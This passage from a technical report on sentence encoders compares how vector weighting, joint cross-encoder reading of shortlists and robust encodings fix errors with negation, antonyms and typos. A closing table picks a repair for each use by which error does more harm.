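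| Encoders | Simple negation, accuracy | Correlation with ratings | Negation and antonyms, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight general-purpose encoders | 77.3 → 81.9 | 86.6 → 85.7 | 59.2 → 73.7 |
| Two older sentence encoders | 72.6 → 76.5 | 86.6 → 85.5 | 33.8 → 45.1 |
| Three built from large language models | | | 65.1 → 77.0 |

Weighting raised scores on simple negation by 0.9 to 6.9 points, but the general-purpose encoders still ranked the negated sentence higher nearly one time in five. Weights learned from simple negation raised these encoders' score on the harder test by only 2.4 points, so weighting, like noise training, works best on the kind of edit used in training.

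The weights take little compute to learn and apply, and they don't require encoding any text again. The loss of about one point in correlation looks small, but Cao did not test search, where topic matters most, and recommends keeping the unweighted vectors for such tasks. A program can store one set of vectors and apply the weights only when a negation would matter.

### Reading both sentences together

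A second model can avoid the single vector by processing both sentences together, as BERT does when given a sentence pair. Attention can then compare "helpful" in one sentence directly with "rude" in the other. Zhuang and Zuccon describe such models as more effective than encoders but say they take a lot of computation.

The second model is slow because of the number of pairs it has to process. Reimers and Gurevych's estimate for BERT works out to about 4.7 milliseconds per pair, so comparing one new query with a million stored texts would take 78 minutes. The usual compromise is to use the encoder to pick a shortlist, then run the second model only on the query paired with each shortlisted text. A shortlist of 60 would take about 0.3 seconds.

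The second model reads only the shortlist, which limits the errors it can correct. It can reject the "rude" sentence if the encoder wrongly places it near the top, but it can't recover the right text if a typo has pushed it off the list. Joint reading therefore mainly repairs undersensitivity, and a system that also has to handle typos needs another repair before the shortlist.

Joint reading does not fully fix even undersensitivity. Chen and colleagues' BERT read its sentences in pairs, yet it often kept its answer after an attacker put in an antonym. Joint reading also does not protect against typos chosen by an attacker. In Jones and colleagues' tests, BERT judged whether two Quora questions were duplicates, and its accuracy fell from 91.3% to 17.4% or less under attack. With agglomerative codes, its accuracy was 85.0% on clean questions and 81.4% under attack.

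### Choosing by the worse error

The choice of repair depends on which mistake does more harm. A service that reuses stored answers can miss a repeated question with little harm, because it can work out the answer again. But if it treats "Can I cancel after Friday?" as "Can I cancel before Friday?", the user gets a wrong answer. Such a service needs to check only the best one or two matches, so reading each one jointly with the new question adds little delay. In duplicate detection, a false match may cause the system to delete a text that someone needs.

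| Use | Worse error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Typed search | Oversensitivity: a typo hides the right result | A good spelling checker, or noise training if there is none; character n-grams for names |
| Duplicate detection | Undersensitivity: texts that differ by a "not" or a number count as the same | A shortlist from the encoder, then joint reading |
| Classification of text from people who want to evade a filter | Oversensitivity: a chosen misspelling changes the label | Robust encodings or a word recogniser; certified training against listed synonyms |
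| Reuse of stored answers | Undersensitivity: the user gets the answer to a different question | Joint reading of the best match, with a new answer in doubtful cases |
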